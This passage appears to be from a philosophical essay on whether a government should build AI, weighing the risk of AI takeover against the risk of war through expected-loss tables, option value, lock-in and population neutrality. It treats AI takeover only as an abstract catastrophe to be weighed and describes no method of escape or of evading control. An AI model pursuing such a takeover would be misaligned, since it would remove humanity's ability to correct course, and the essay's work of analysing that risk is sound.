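Critics of longtermism sometimes appeal to neutrality about creating good lives to deny that extinction is much worse than near-extinction. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, agrees that neutrality has this effect on Parfit's three outcomes, but adds that it plausibly also makes peace and extinction incommensurable, although peace is far better for everyone alive. Broome finds a similar result for climate change. Climate change will kill huge numbers of people but also change the size of later generations,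 so a neutral range would imply that it is probably not bad. He considers this absurd and rejects the range. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, defends the milder idea that the worlds with and without the extra people are roughly comparable, or "on a par", and argues that it can withstand Broome's objections.

Broome suggests that neutrality may still hold as a claim about duty. Even if a couple would make the world better by having a child, they might do nothing wrong by choosing not to. If governments likewise have no duty to consider how many people will live in the future, this government could disregard the missing trillion people and build.

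### Options that do well on most weightings

The slower launch is attractive even without a theory of bargaining. The table compares expected losses under several sets of weights. The last row allows for takeovers that lead to vast suffering (see "When suffering risks reverse the ranking").

| What counts | Abstain | Build | Slower launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Long-term value, recovery factor 0.9, takeover value 0 | 1% | 2% | 1.3% |
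| Long-term value, recovery factor 0.7, takeover value 0 | 3% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Long-term value, recovery factor 0.9, takeover value 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Long-term value, recovery factor 0.9, takeover value −1 | 1% | 4% | 2.3% |

The slower launch is best in two rows and worst in none. That is a good reason to choose it if the adviser has no idea which row is right, but the count depends on which rows are included. Someone could make abstaining look safer by adding more rows in which takeovers are terrible. Choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best is smallest would require an exchange rate between lives and long-term value, which the adviser was trying to avoid.

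Looking for more options is useful because the original choice may have been too narrow. An option that lowers both risks is better on any weights that treat both catastrophes as bad. Other options postpone permanent decisions until people know more. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests clauses that require governments to reauthorise major treaties and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

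### Keeping the choice open

Uncertainty about the weights may be a reason to fear a takeover more than a war. A war is as final as extinction for the people it kills, but its survivors can still change course. Nobody can do that after extinction, and humans probably couldn't after a takeover. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great *option value* in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it.

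To see what this adds to the recovery factor, suppose a human future is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 if people stick to their present aims, so it is worth 1 on average. If people in every bad future would recognise the problem and raise the value to 0, the average would be 1.5, so the ability to change course would be worth 0.5.

If a war destroys 10% of this ability along with 10% of everything else, the recovery factor is still 0.9, and a takeover that leaves nothing of value still destroys 100%, so option value doesn't change how the two compare. Option value matters if the war damages this ability more than it damages everything else. If survivors kept only half of the ability but 90% of everything else, the recovery factor would fall to (0.9 + 0.25)/1.5, or about 0.77.

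If the AI's future has some value, it also matters whether anyone can correct it. If the human future is worth 1.5 instead of 1, a takeover value of 0.5 falls to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Building and abstaining were tied at 0.5 in the table above, but at 0.33 building would lose 1.3% and abstaining 1%.

But the extra 0.5 counts only if the original estimates left it out. When Greenblatt estimated that an AI's future would be worth 10 to 30% as much as a human one, he already expected people to improve their values. Lowering his figure because humans can learn would count the same advantage twice. So would adjusting a recovery factor that already allows for survivors reforming their institutions.

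A stronger objection is that survivors may lock in bad values instead of correcting them. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of Siebe Rozendal's master's thesis, argues that people able and motivated to change course would probably not have created a terrible future. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about suffering risks. In the example, if people could rescue only one bad future in five, the ability to do so would be worth 0.1 instead of 0.5.

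Even careful reflection might not lead to good choices. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* expects many people to endorse harsh punishment or accept enormous suffering for great benefits. The commenter adds that if AIs wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, it would be no comfort that they first reflected at length on whether to make them green or blue. The post quotes Lukas Gloor, a researcher on suffering risks, who thinks that people often exaggerate option value, but that it still makes preventing extinction more important because later people will know things that we don't.

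Lock-in is a greater danger after a war that leaves one dictator ahead in the race for AI than after a complete collapse (see "How much of the future survives a nuclear war"). The recovery factor should include that danger, so subtracting it from the option value as well would count it twice.

### Whether the calculation is too uncertain to use

A takeover could be from less than twice to more than 30 times as bad as a war, given recovery factors from 0.7 to 0.97 and takeover values from 0 to 0.5. Many people will conclude that nobody should base a decision on numbers that vary this much. Giving one confident answer hides this disagreement.

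Yet the government still has to build or abstain. The chance of war if it abstains is five times the chance of takeover if it builds. If it decides by comparing outcomes, building implies that a takeover is less than five times as bad as a war, and abstaining implies that it is more. Leaving an effect out of the comparison also gives it a weight. Broome observes that we usually ignore the effects of our actions on population even when they are predictable, which treats those effects as neutral.

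This reply doesn't apply to everyone. A government might abstain because it thinks it has no right to impose the risk, whatever the ratio, and someone who thinks the outcomes are incommensurable can choose either option without implying any ratio. But people who do compare the outcomes don't need exact weights. They only need to judge whether a takeover is more or less than five times as bad as a war, which is easier.

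If a government leaves its weights unstated, its ministries can also use different ones. Suppose one ministry accepts an extra percentage point of takeover risk to lower war risk by three points, while another accepts eight extra points of war risk to lower takeover risk by one. Together they leave takeover risk unchanged and raise war risk by five points, which is worse on any weights that count war as bad.
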